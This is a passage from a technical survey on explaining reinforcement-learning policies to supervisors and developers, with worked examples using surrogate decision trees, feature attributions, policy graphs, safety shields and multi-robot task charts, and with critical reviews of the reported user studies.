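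Steering is a harder test, because the vessel acts on the tree's mistakes. With the 681-leaf tree steering, the vessel hit an obstacle about 3% more often than with the policy. When only the tree failed, the two paths were usually similar. They differed most in runs where the policy failed. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that the tree had too little data on such situations or too few leaves for them, or that the policy had never learned a sensible strategy there. Whatever the cause, the explanation is least reliable when the policy fails, which is when a supervisor most needs it. Gjærum and colleagues propose using a large gap between tree and policy as an alarm.

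No overall failure rate is reported for the newer trees, only paths from a few starting points. According to the text, the 312-leaf and 100-leaf trees both completed the run from one difficult start, but the captions label both runs as failures. The 312-leaf tree docked from two other starts, though in one of these runs it took a different route from the policy's and earned less reward.

Gjærum and colleagues consider replacing the network with the tree, which would make the tree's explanations exact, but find that the network still steers better.

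### From a leaf to a feature attribution

The explanation for each control comes from the formula in the leaf that the current state reaches. The attribution for feature $f$ is its weight times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such products:

$$I_f = \frac{w_f x_f}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

An invented leaf for the force of one stern thruster shows the calculation. The last column gives the heading under which each feature appears on the seafarer's display.

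| Feature | Value | Weight | Product | Attribution | Seafarer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ahead to berth | 20 m | 0.9 | 18 | 0.300 | Distance to berth |
| Distance sideways to berth | 5 m | −0.8 | −4 | −0.067 | Distance to berth |
| Heading difference | 0.2 rad | 10 | 2 | 0.033 | Heading |
| Forward speed | 0.5 m/s | −40 | −20 | −0.333 | Velocity |
| Sideways speed | 0.1 m/s | −20 | −2 | −0.033 | Velocity |
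| Rate of turn | 0.01 rad/s | 100 | 1 | 0.017 | Velocity |
| Distance to obstacle | 8 m | 1.25 | 10 | 0.167 | Obstacle |
| Direction of obstacle | 0.6 rad | −5 | −3 | −0.050 | Obstacle |

Without their signs, the products add up to 60, so the attribution for forward speed is −20/60, or −0.333. The minus sign means the forward speed reduces the thruster's force.

SESAME's trajectory plot showed the feature with the largest weight but ignored the feature's current value. Multiplying each weight by its feature's value avoids that mistake and is fast enough to do while the vessel moves. *SHAP*, a widely used attribution method, needs far more computation. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a thesis on another marine task, found that attributions from linear model trees looked comparable to SHAP's.

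However, the formula leaves out the constant. If the constant in the invented leaf is 12 kN, the thruster's force is 14 kN, and the eight features together account for only 2 kN of it. In a leaf where every weight is zero, there is nothing to attribute.

It also leaves out the path through the tree. Suppose a node tests whether the berth is within 30 m, and the leaf below it gives distance a weight of zero. Distance determined which formula applied, but its attribution is zero. Both docking papers acknowledge this gap. SESAME's plot has the opposite gap, since it shows features from the path but nothing from the leaf.

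Features with values near zero cause a less obvious problem. Once the vessel had docked, the 681-leaf tree attributed every control mainly to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues consider this correct because those features were still changing while the distance to the berth was almost constant. But the formula would favour the obstacle anyway, because it multiplies each feature's value by a weight. After docking, the distance to the berth is close to zero, so its attribution is too, however large the weight. The vessel may be holding still because it has arrived, but the attributions would barely show this.

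### Two displays for two kinds of user

The developer's display plots a whole run step by step, with curves for the attributions, the state and the five controls. Shading marks the gap between the tree's output and the policy's. The display takes too long to read for live use.

The seafarer's display shows the vessel in the harbour, with the state and the thrusters' actions drawn on the vessel, along with the total force and turning effect. Beside it are four importance scores, for distance to berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The software calculates them by adding up each feature's absolute attributions across the five controls, then adding up these totals within each feature group. Combining the controls makes sense because a thruster's force and angle mean little separately.

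Gjærum and colleagues justify the difference by comparing the two users:

| | Developer | Seafarer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Analyses recorded runs without pressure | Has to judge the situation as it unfolds |
| Risk | Works in a simulator | Could face injury or damage to the vessel |
| Knowledge | Good at analysis, may not know seamanship | Knows seamanship, may not be trained in analysis |
| Other information | Relies on the display | Has other instruments and can look around |
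| Response to an error | Studies it | Takes over |

The case for a simple display is plausible, since a seafarer watching several screens while approaching a quay has little attention to spare. But the team reports no interviews with seafarers, and a simpler display could leave out something they need. Developers can see where the tree and the policy disagree, but the description of the seafarer's display includes no such warning, even though the seafarer would have to act on it.

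The seafarer also never sees the tree. The scores show which kinds of information mattered, but not the rule that connects that information to the thrusters. A high obstacle score doesn't show how close the vessel would have to get before it backed away. It also doesn't show whether the obstacle made the vessel push harder or ease off, because adding absolute values removes the signs. To predict the next manoeuvre, a seafarer has to rely on the vessel's current motion and on experience. The developer's plots don't include the tree either, but a developer can compare many states and work out parts of the rule.

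The velocity score is the easiest to misread. In the invented leaf, the vessel is moving forward at 0.5 m/s, about one knot, and the velocity group accounts for 38% of the attribution, more than any other group. In a second invented leaf, the vessel is moving forward at 2 m/s, the weight of forward speed is −5, and everything else is the same. Although the vessel is moving four times as fast, the product for forward speed shrinks to −10 and velocity's share falls to 26%.

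An operator who mistook the score for the vessel's speed might intervene when the vessel was creeping along and relax when it was approaching too fast. Gjærum and colleagues warn against this mistake, but naming the score "Velocity" makes it more likely. The grouping of features adds to the confusion, since the velocity score combines three features and the heading score only one.

### What seafarers have tested

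Seafarers have not tested the docking display. The 2021 paper calls for users to evaluate both displays, including how quickly they convey information and how they affect trust. Gjærum's (2023) doctoral thesis, which collects the docking papers, still presents the displays as suggestions.

The same research group came closer to the missing rule in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), which used the 312-leaf tree to answer "what if" questions. An answer might be that the bow thruster would have pushed half as hard if the vessel had drifted sideways slightly less. The program searches nearby leaves for a state that differs little from the current one, preferably in few features, but leads to a clearly different action. It then gives that state to the network and reports the network's output. An error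 in the tree can therefore lead to a poorly chosen example, but not to a false statement about the policy.

Each answer took 0.036 seconds on average. However, some answers may describe impossible situations. Moving the vessel away from the quay also changes its distance to the berth, so changing only one of these distances may be impossible in the harbour. Gjærum and colleagues solved this problem for a simulated pendulum by choosing independent features, but expect this to be much harder for the vessel. They also do not settle whether the answers help people.

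Marine officers have tried a related kind of explanation for a collision-avoidance planner that doesn't use RL. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) drew the planner's proposed route on a map beside the original route and an alternative. They included a short text giving the objective on which the proposal improved most, such as the distance at which two ships would pass. The planner adds up separate costs for each objective, so the text comes from the planner's own calculation, without a surrogate.

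Four experienced officers watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each of the planner's proposals. They found the comparisons useful for understanding the planner, but they were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and the explanations added to their workload. One officer largely ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the route was clear enough. When two ships approached head-on, three of the four officers declined the proposal. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The planner had rated that manoeuvre no better than its own proposal.

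The study can't show whether explanations improve supervision, because it had only four participants, no comparison group and a video that participants could pause. It does support the docking team's concern about overload. It also suggests that officers want more navigational detail than four scores, since Jose and colleagues attribute some of the doubts to the lack of the chart, radar and camera views that navigators normally have.

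### Underwater vehicles out of sight

A sparse display suits the seafarer partly because other information is at hand. That isn't true for operators of underwater vehicles, who can't look out of a window to check on the vehicle and whose link to it carries little data. The systems built for these operators explain conventional autonomy software, not RL policies, but they address the same problem, which is that supervisors are puzzled by behaviour that makes sense to the machine's designers.

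*Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes a vehicle that, on its way to the next survey area, may surface to get a satellite position, then dive and continue. An inexperienced operator might not know why, and operators who lose trust may interrupt missions unnecessarily. The proposed remedy is to distil the software's behaviour into a decision tree and report the reason for each change in behaviour as a sentence.

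Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, developed the idea with the marine software company SeeByte. Their tree has at most 15 leaves and uses five features, such as the current objective and whether there is an obstacle, to identify which of six behaviours the vehicle is carrying out. It was right about 90% of the time in simulation. In a trial with two real surface vessels on the Charles River in Boston, it was right for 99% of 1,331 recorded states. The trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours the tree had confused in simulation, so the higher figure doesn't mean that real conditions are easier.

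This tree is small enough to read, but its explanations can still be wrong. In one of the team's four examples, the explanation was wrong because the progress feature did not show that the vehicle had already begun its survey. The team suspects that the software has an internal state missing from the five features. A larger tree would not fix that. Gavriilidis and colleagues evaluated the explanations only informally and left a formal user study for later.

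Other work with operators has produced some encouraging results. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat interface that operators use beside a chart of the mission. Its explanations come from a model built from an expert's commentary on videos of missions. An earlier study associated using chat and chart together with better situational awareness. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a Heriot-Watt University thesis, compared users' preferences for explanations that give causes, answer "what if" questions or contrast one action with another. It found that some styles improved situational awareness more than others. Both projects used explanations in words, so their results are weak evidence that importance scores like those on the docking display would help operators.

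## Policy graphs: which situation leads to which action, and what follows

A policy graph groups similar states and links the groups with arrows. It shows what the agent will probably do next and where that leads, whereas the docking display showed which features mattered at one moment. An analyst can build the graph from recorded behaviour alone, without looking inside the neural network.

### Twenty transitions from the inspection drone

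To group the inspection drone's states, the analyst first turns charge and obstacle distance into *predicates*, statements that are either true or false. Three are enough here: "battery low" (charge below 30%), "obstacle near" (within 5 m) and "at base". The invented log below has one entry a minute, and each action lasts until the next entry.

| Minute | Charge | Obstacle | Action | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
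| 0 | 57% | 40 m | continue | path clear |
| 1 | 55% | 22 m | continue | path clear |
| 2 | 53% | 4 m | avoid | obstacle near |
| 3 | 51% | 18 m | continue | path clear |
| 4 | 49% | 35 m | continue | path clear |
| 5 | 47% | 12 m | continue | path clear |
| 6 | 45% | 3 m | avoid | obstacle near |
| 7 | 43% | 4 m | avoid | obstacle near |
| 8 | 41% | 15 m | continue | path clear |
| 9 | 39% | 30 m | continue | path clear |
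| 10 | 37% | 3 m | avoid | obstacle near |
| 11 | 35% | 16 m | continue | path clear |
| 12 | 33% | 28 m | continue | path clear |
| 13 | 31% | 25 m | return | path clear |
| 14 | 29% | 20 m | return | battery low |
| 15 | 27% | 3 m | avoid | battery low |
| 16 | 25% | 14 m | return | battery low |
| 17 | 23% | 19 m | return | battery low |
| 18 | 21% | 4 m | avoid | battery low |
| 19 | 19% | 11 m | return | battery low |
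| 20 | 17% | – | – | at base |

Every state with a low battery goes into the same group, whether or not an obstacle is near. The analyst then counts the steps from one entry to the next. Ten of the twenty steps start from "path clear". In six of these, the drone continues and the path stays clear, so the arrow for that step gets a probability of 6/10.

| From | Action | To | Count | Probability |
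|---|---|---|---|---|
| path clear | continue | path clear | 6 | 0.60 |
| path clear | continue | obstacle near | 3 | 0.30 |
| path clear | return | battery low | 1 | 0.10 |
| obstacle near | avoid | path clear | 3 | 0.75 |
| obstacle near | avoid | obstacle near | 1 | 0.25 |
| battery low | return | battery low | 3 | 0.50 |
| battery low | avoid | battery low | 2 | 0.33 |
| battery low | return | at base | 1 | 0.17 |

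If the path is clear, the drone will continue with probability 0.9 and return with probability 0.1. To predict the action after that, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the arrows. The probability of "continue" is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. For "avoid" it is 0.33 and for "return" 0.13.

This calculation assumes that what happens next depends only on the current node, not on the exact charge within it. The assumption is wrong here because "path clear" covers charges from 57% down to 31%. The graph gives a 10% chance of turning back at both ends of that range, but the drone never turned back at 57% and did so at 31%.

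To answer questions such as why the drone turned back, later work on policy graphs uses a procedure that Hayes and Shah devised in 2017. It looks for similar states in which the agent usually did something else, and lists the predicates that differ. At minute 14, the battery is low and no obstacle is near. In the most similar group of states, "path clear", the drone usually continues, and only the battery predicate differs. The procedure therefore gives the low battery as the reason for turning back.

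But the drone had turned back a minute earlier, at 31%. All three predicates were false then, as they were in the nine states where it continued. The graph therefore cannot explain the decision that an operator would ask about.

### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

The analyst chose the groups above. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) instead used an algorithm to group the states, and called the result an *abstract policy graph*. The algorithm requires recorded transitions, the policy and its *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Many RL methods learn this function along with the policy.

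The algorithm first discards transitions in which the finished policy would act differently, since recordings from training include the actions of earlier versions. It puts the remaining states into one group per action. Then it calculates how important each yes-or-no feature $f$ is within each group $c$:

$$I_f(c) = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values of the group's states where the feature is false and where it is true, and $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the shares of such states. The algorithm finds the group and feature with the largest absolute importance and splits the group on that feature. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a chosen threshold, then counts transitions as above.

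In the drone's log, the "avoid" group has six states, four with enough charge and two with a low battery. If the first four have an average value of 40 and the other two an average of 10, the importance of "battery low" is 30 × √(4/6 × 2/6), or about 14.1. With a threshold of 5, the algorithm would split the group. "Obstacle near" is true of all six states, so its importance is zero.

Because the algorithm starts from the actions, the policy acts the same way in all the recorded states within a node. Its use of values is less reliable. States with the same expected reward often have similar futures, but a long, safe flight home could have the same expected reward as a short, risky one.

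The worst-case running time is proportional to $|F|^2 n$ for $|F|$ features and $n$ transitions. A transition can go through at most $|F|$ splits, and the algorithm recalculates the importance of all $|F|$ features after each split.

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on PrereqWorld, an invented manufacturing task in which an agent must make some items before it can make others. In one graph, a node contained exactly the states in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and in those states the agent made item 1. Items 2 and 3 were the prerequisites for item 1, so a supervisor could check this strategy against the rules of the task.

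A task with 15 items has 32,768 possible states. The algorithm correctly identified whether a feature mattered to a decision over 93% of the time after seeing 10% of the non-final states, and 98.7% of the time after seeing 80%. Its predictions of later actions were consistently correct when the outcome of every action was certain. When chance played a part, the predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. The graphs also stayed small as the task grew from 32 states to more than a billion.

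PrereqWorld suits the method unusually well because all its features have yes-or-no values. The policies also came from an exact calculation, not a neural network. Topin and Veloso were still running their user study when they published, but another group later showed one of their graphs to people.

### Nodes with labels in plain English

CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) adds an English description to each node of a policy graph. Four researchers introduced the method in 2022, and Liu, McCalmon and colleagues extended it in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023).

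The method starts from at most 500 recorded steps. A decision tree learns to distinguish the recorded states from artificial ones spread evenly over the whole range, so its leaves enclose the regions where real states cluster. These leaves become the nodes of the graph. Pruning the tree higher up merges leaves and gives a smaller graph.

The user writes the predicates, such as "moving left slowly". A predicate goes into a node's label if it is true of a large enough share of the node's states. The software joins predicates with "and" if they tend to occur together and with "or" if they don't. This can produce vague labels. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, one node's label describes the cart as moving left or right, and on the left or in the middle. Hayes and Shah's stricter method includes only predicates that are true of every state in a node, and it produced no label for this node.

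The 2023 version also lets users ask "what if" questions. It outlines in red the nodes where the policy's choice of action is most certain, on the assumption that the choice matters most there, although the choice can also be certain where little is at stake. The user can pick a different action in one of these nodes. The software then forces that action, lets the policy continue, and reports the number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. For example, a user could ask what would happen if the drone kept inspecting with a low battery.

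Liu and colleagues tested the labels on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to get out of a valley. The car is too weak to drive straight to the goal on the right, so it first has to climb the left slope to gain momentum, which makes the policy hard to guess. The team showed 163 online workers a picture of the car and asked which node it belonged to and what the car would do next. Each worker saw one kind of graph or none.

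| Graph | Workers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's method | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| An earlier method with pictures for nodes | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but the results table has 70% and 16%. The advantage is large either way, though the study mostly shows the value of labels. The graph made with Topin and Veloso's method had no labels, and only one worker in 39 could match the picture to a node. The study can't show whether CAPS also groups states better.

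The second study tested the "what if" questions with students from various subjects. For Mountain Car, 21 of 44 students (48%) became more confident that they understood the agent, and eight became less confident. For a simpler grid task, 15 of 51 (29%) became more confident and ten became less confident, but 31 had started at the highest level, so their confidence couldn't rise. The abstract's figure of 68.2% matches neither result. The study had no comparison group, and the students also saw the ordinary graph, so the "what if" answers may not have caused the gains.

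CAPS would be harder to apply to the docking vessel, because each arrow needs a distinct action and the vessel's controls are continuous. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing such controls into bands, but warn that this can lose a lot of information.

### Marking risk on the graph

*xSRL* builds on CAPS and adds safety to the graph. Alongside the policy, it trains two estimators. One predicts future task reward, and the other predicts future safety violations:

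$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\, c_{t'}\right]$$

Here $c_{t'}$ is the cost of any violation at step $t'$, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ discounts later violations. If a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the result is the probability of a violation.

These two numbers are the local explanation for a single state and action. To connect them to the global explanation, the software averages the numbers over all the states in a node and prints the averages on the graph. A reader can then follow the arrows and see where risk rises or falls. However, an average can hide a high-risk state. If nine states in a node have a risk of 0.02 and the tenth has a risk of 0.82, the node shows 0.10.

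The arrows can also show why the agent acted. Some agents have one policy for the task and another for safety, which takes over when the estimated risk is too high. The graph marks each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy chose the action in most of the node's states. On the inspection drone's graph, "continue" might be a task decision and "avoid" a safety decision.

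Developers can use the risk numbers to look for weaknesses. The team forced harmful actions on a simulated agent in states the graph had marked as risky. When they did this half the time, the agent's safety score fell by about 72%. They then added a *shield*, a program that replaces an action if its estimated risk exceeds a limit. The shield made the agent safer without retraining.

The graphs are not very faithful to the agents' behavior. For the original agent, the graph predicted 63.4% of actions correctly in normal conditions. For three agents with added protection, it predicted only 32% to 34%. *xSRL* states in its introduction that the error in the risk estimates is below 33.5%, but its results show this for only one of five agents. For the other four, the error was between 43% and 63%.

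The user study had 270 participants, who were students or recruited online. They watched videos of an agent crossing a simulated area containing obstacles, both with and without protection from attacks. Each participant saw one of three explanations: the two numbers for particular risky states, a plain CAPS graph, or the combined graph. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also picked the safer of two agents.

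| | Numbers only | CAPS graph | Combined graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unprotected agents | 48.1% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers, protected agents | 68.9% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Picked the safer agent (AdvExRL) | 40.0% | 83.3% | 70.0% |
| Picked the safer agent (RRL-MF) | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Picked the safer agent (SQRL) | 76.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Of the three protection methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF use a separate safety policy, while SQRL trains a single policy for both the task and safety.

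The table gives little support for the paper's conclusion that combining the explanations works best. A graph helped with most questions, but adding the numbers to it made no difference for unprotected agents and raised the score by 3.7 points for protected ones. With 90 people per explanation, that increase could easily be chance. The 73.7% is also in doubt, because the paper's separate figures for the three protected agents average only 64.5%. If those figures are right, the combined graph's advantage is larger.

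People also scored best on the protected agents, whose graphs were the least faithful. So people can answer questions like these correctly even when the graph doesn't predict the agent's actions well. The videos may have helped too, since they showed whether the agent succeeded.

### A shield explained by three trees

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also explains safety, but it uses trees instead of a policy graph and explains a shield rather than the policy. The shield calculates the risk of each action from a model of the environment and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen limit.

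In their example, a vehicle is 4 m from an obstacle, and an operator asks why it is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree sorts the situation into one of four categories. In a *safe* state every action is acceptable, and in a *critical* state only some are. In a *dangerous* state every action is too risky, so the shield permits only the least risky one. In an *unsafe* state the violation has already happened. The tree classifies this state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m.

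The second tree, which covers the actions, shows that only braking is acceptable because the distance is less than 5 m. The third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would be 2 m from the obstacle after one step. Even if it braked then, it would hit the obstacle within two more steps.

Like a policy graph, this third tree shows consequences, but only for a vehicle that takes the safest available action from then on, which the learned policy might not do. None of the trees shows which permitted action the policy will choose.

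Dividing the explanation into levels keeps each tree fairly small. For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield's full table has 232,216 entries. A single tree for that table has 555 nodes, while the first-level tree has 57 and the second-level trees average 45. For an aircraft taxiing along a centreline, the single tree has 39 nodes, the first-level tree has 21, and the second-level trees have about six each.

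The first tree reproduces the shield's categories exactly, so it avoids the fidelity problem found in *xSRL*. The weak point is the model of the environment, which was not fully accurate in the motorway simulation, so a few crashes occurred during training despite the shield. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study for later. A tree with 57 nodes might be too large for someone who wants to know why a drone is not allowed to fly on.

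### Letting the graph take control

An analyst can test a policy graph in the same way as the docking tree, by using it to control the system. At each step, a program finds the node for the current state and takes the action that was most common there.

In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao built policy graphs for CartPole, where the aim is to keep the pole up for 200 steps. Their first graph used ten predicates and often let the pole fall or the cart run off the track. The predicates could not describe a pole that leans but stays steady because the cart is moving, a gap that the explanations alone might never have revealed. The graph worked after the team added two predicates for this situation.

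They then trained 105 agents and built a graph for each.

| Who chooses the action | Runs that lasted 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Original network | 78.65% |
| Policy graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, picked at random each step | 72.95% |
| Network or random action, picked at random each step | 5.54% |
| Random action | 0% |

Mixing random actions into the network's strategy ruined the run, but mixing in the graph's actions (third row) lowered the success rate by only about six points. This suggests that the graph's actions don't work against the network's strategy.

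Even so, controllers with similar success rates can behave differently. When the team ran both controllers from the same random starting points, the correlation between them was only 0.26 for how far the cart moved and 0.55 for the movement of the pole. Operators usually need to understand the run in progress, but Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the general strategy and may not explain individual runs precisely.

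*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) repeats the test in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. Ten predicates describe what each cook is holding, the state of the pots and where things are. These predicates allow more than 37 million combinations, so a cook will sometimes reach a state that isn't in the graph. The program then uses a state from the graph that differs in one predicate or, if there is none, picks an action at random.

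The study compared two agents that choose their actions from the graph. The *greedy* agent always takes the most common action in a node, while the *stochastic* agent chooses among the actions with their recorded probabilities. In two of the five kitchens, the greedy agent scored higher than the original agent, but as with the Road Runner tree, a higher score doesn't make the graph a better explanation. In another kitchen, the greedy agent hardly functioned, while the stochastic agent came close to the original's score. The study recommends stochastic graphs for explanations because they were more consistent.

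In one kitchen, the policy graph worked well only when it included a predicate for the partner's position. Policy graphs for teams of agents raise more problems like this.

The test checks only whether the graph reproduces behaviour, not whether its answers make sense to people. When the Overcooked researchers asked why a cook had not moved up, the answer listed nearby states in which the cook would have done so. They could not readily tell from this list why the cook had gone left.

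### How many nodes?

The drone's first graph combined two kinds of low-battery state in one node. The drone returned home in four of the six states and avoided an obstacle in the other two. A program that followed the node's most common action would send the drone home even when a branch was 3 m away. Splitting the node would fix this, but every split makes the graph harder to read.

CAPS chooses the size with a score that adds up three costs:

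$$\text{score} = \text{value error} + \text{average entropy} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes}$$

The value error measures how well the graph's arrows predict future reward. *Entropy* measures how mixed the actions in a node are. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action there and 1 bit if the agent splits evenly between two actions. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each extra node, and the best graph is the one with the lowest score.

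The table applies this to the drone's log, leaving out the value error and the "at base" node and setting $\lambda$ to 0.1. The match is the share of the 20 logged actions that are the most common action in their node.

| How the states are grouped | Nodes | Match | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 45% | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| By battery only | 2 | 65% | 1.06 | 1.26 |
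| The first graph | 3 | 85% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| By battery and obstacle | 4 | 95% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Every state on its own | 20 | 100% | 0 | 2.00 |

A one-node graph shows only that the drone usually continues. A twenty-node graph matches the log perfectly but only repeats it, so it would not help with a flight that started at 56% charge, because no node would fit. With this $\lambda$, four nodes are best. If $\lambda$ were above about 0.35, the three-node graph would be best, but it would not show how the drone handles obstacles on the way home. No formula can set $\lambda$, because the right value depends on what the operator has time to read and which mistakes would be serious.

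Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off for written explanations in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Their software groups recorded states by levels such as "low" and "high" and lists the conditions under which the agent takes each action. It leaves out what happens next, so the result is like a policy graph without arrows. A program then turns these explanations into rules, such as "if these conditions hold, tilt the antenna up", and applies them. If rules for different actions fit the same state, the program compares how often the agent took each action under those conditions.

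They tested this on three standard simulated tasks and on simulated mobile-phone antennas. These are the averages for different numbers of levels:

| Levels per feature | Conditions listed | Conditions shared by several actions | Same action as the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 74.7% |
| 4 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 76.8% |
| 6 | 21.3 | 0.6 | 79.8% |
| 7 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 79.4% |

Going from two levels to six made the explanations 44% longer and removed most of the conflicts, but raised the match by only five points. A seventh level did not raise the match further.

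The rules also controlled the agent directly, with mixed results. On Mountain Car, five-level rules matched the policy in 91.6% of states and got the car out of the valley in some runs. On CartPole, where a pole that starts to fall leaves little room for error, two-level rules matched the policy in 73.2% of states on average but earned only 17.4% of the best score.

Choosing better predicates can make an explanation more faithful, as can adding nodes or levels. In the four-node drone graph, moving the "battery low" threshold from 30% to 32% removes the last mismatch, the turn at 31% charge. The graph then matches all 20 actions with the same four nodes, and it also shows why the drone turned back. The two extra predicates for CartPole helped in a similar way, and Rieder and colleagues found that one well-chosen predicate could greatly shrink their largest tree.

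Finding such predicates takes knowledge of the task, though software can help set the thresholds. Terra and colleagues trained a small decision tree on each feature to find the values at which the agent's actions change. On Mountain Car, two-level rules with these thresholds matched the policy in 81.8% of states, compared with 68.3% when the threshold was the median.

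## Diagrams of how several robots share a task

A policy graph for one robot does not extend easily to a team. The graph would need a node for every *joint state*, meaning every combination of the robots' individual situations, and the combinations multiply. The inspection drone's first policy graph had four nodes and three actions. For $N$ such drones, there are $4^N$ joint states and $3^N$ joint actions:

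| Drones | Joint states | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |

Drawing a separate graph for each drone avoids this growth, since ten drones would need only 40 nodes. But separate graphs don't show how the robots depend on each other. An operator who sees a robot standing still needs to know whether it has failed or is waiting for another robot to help.

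### From joint states to a chart of tasks

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) reduced a team's behaviour to a chart of completed tasks. In its simulated example, one aerial robot and two ground robots carry out a rescue mission on a small grid. Rescuing the victim requires the aerial robot and a ground robot, and removing an obstacle requires both ground robots. Any robot can put out the fire, but the obstacle and a wall block the way to it.

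The method first builds a policy graph for the whole team from simulated runs. Six predicates describe each robot's situation, such as whether it has detected the victim, so a team of three has 18 predicates and 262,144 possible combinations. The trained robots reached only 63 of these joint states, with 577 transitions between them. A team of four reached 732 joint states, and a team of five reached 839.

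Even 63 nodes are too many for most readers, so the method picks out the most probable path from the start of the mission to its end. Taking negative logarithms turns the product of its step probabilities $p_t$ into a sum:

$$-\log P(\text{path}) = \sum_t -\log p_t$$

An ordinary route-finding algorithm can then find the most probable path by finding the shortest one. For example, a path whose two steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has a total probability of 0.45 and a length of 0.80. A path with two steps of probability 0.6 has a total probability of 0.36 and a length of 1.02, so the algorithm selects the first.

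Finally, the method discards all the movement and keeps only the moments when a robot finishes a task. In the example, a path of eight joint states becomes three columns:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial robot | victim | – | fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | victim | obstacle | – |

Robots with the same task in the same column did it together. The chart also shows that ground robot 1 can't start on the obstacle until ground robot 2 has finished with the victim.

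However, the chart doesn't distinguish the environment's rules from the team's strategy. The obstacle comes before the fire because it blocks the way. Nothing in the task requires the rescue to come first, so that part of the order seems to be a strategy, but the chart shows both in the same way.

The most probable path may also be rare, and the chart does not show how often it would occur. If each of its seven steps had a probability of 0.8, the whole path would occur in 21% of runs. The path for five robots has 24 joint states, and with the same probability per step it would occur in 0.6% of runs.

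### Answering "when" and "why not"

The software answers questions about particular decisions in words. For "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?", it divides the joint states into those where the rescue happens and those where it doesn't, and looks for the shortest condition that separates them. A simplified version needs only three predicates, one for each robot that might detect the victim:

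| Aerial robot detects victim | Ground robot 1 detects victim | Ground robot 2 detects victim | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| any other combination | | | no |

The first and third rows differ only in ground robot 2, so they merge into "the aerial robot and ground robot 1 detect the victim". The second and third rows merge in the same way into "the aerial robot and ground robot 2 detect the victim". The answer joins these two conditions with "or".

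In the worst case, the work done by this procedure, the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, grows roughly as $3^n$ for $n$ predicates, which is about 387 million for the 18 predicates of the three-robot mission. Boggess and colleagues therefore use knowledge of the task to keep only the relevant predicates. A question about the victim needs two per robot, or six in all, which reduces the figure to $3^6 = 729$. The software could not answer a "when" question about four rescue robots within an hour without this filter, but took 0.03 seconds with it. With the filter, it answered a question about 19 warehouse robots in less than four seconds.

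The filter also improves the content of the answers. The unfiltered answer about the aerial robot included the irrelevant detail that ground robot 1 had not detected the fire or the obstacle, and left out the need for a second robot. But whoever sets up the filter specifies that a rescue takes two robots, so a mistake there would carry over into the explanation.

For "why not" questions, the software lists the predicates that differ, as Hayes and Shah's procedure does for a single robot. For example, it answers that two robots aren't removing an obstacle because neither has detected it. For "what" questions, the software reports the robot's most frequent relevant action.

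### Charts compared with animations

Boggess and colleagues tested the charts and the software's written answers with 116 people recruited through university mailing lists, 107 of them under 35. Each person answered two questions using charts and two using animated clips of the most probable path. A typical question was which robots were needed to remove an obstacle. They also answered 12 questions using the written answers, half filtered and half unfiltered. They then rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities: understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust.

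| Explanation | Correct answers | Clearly higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chart | 1.8 of 2 | completeness only |
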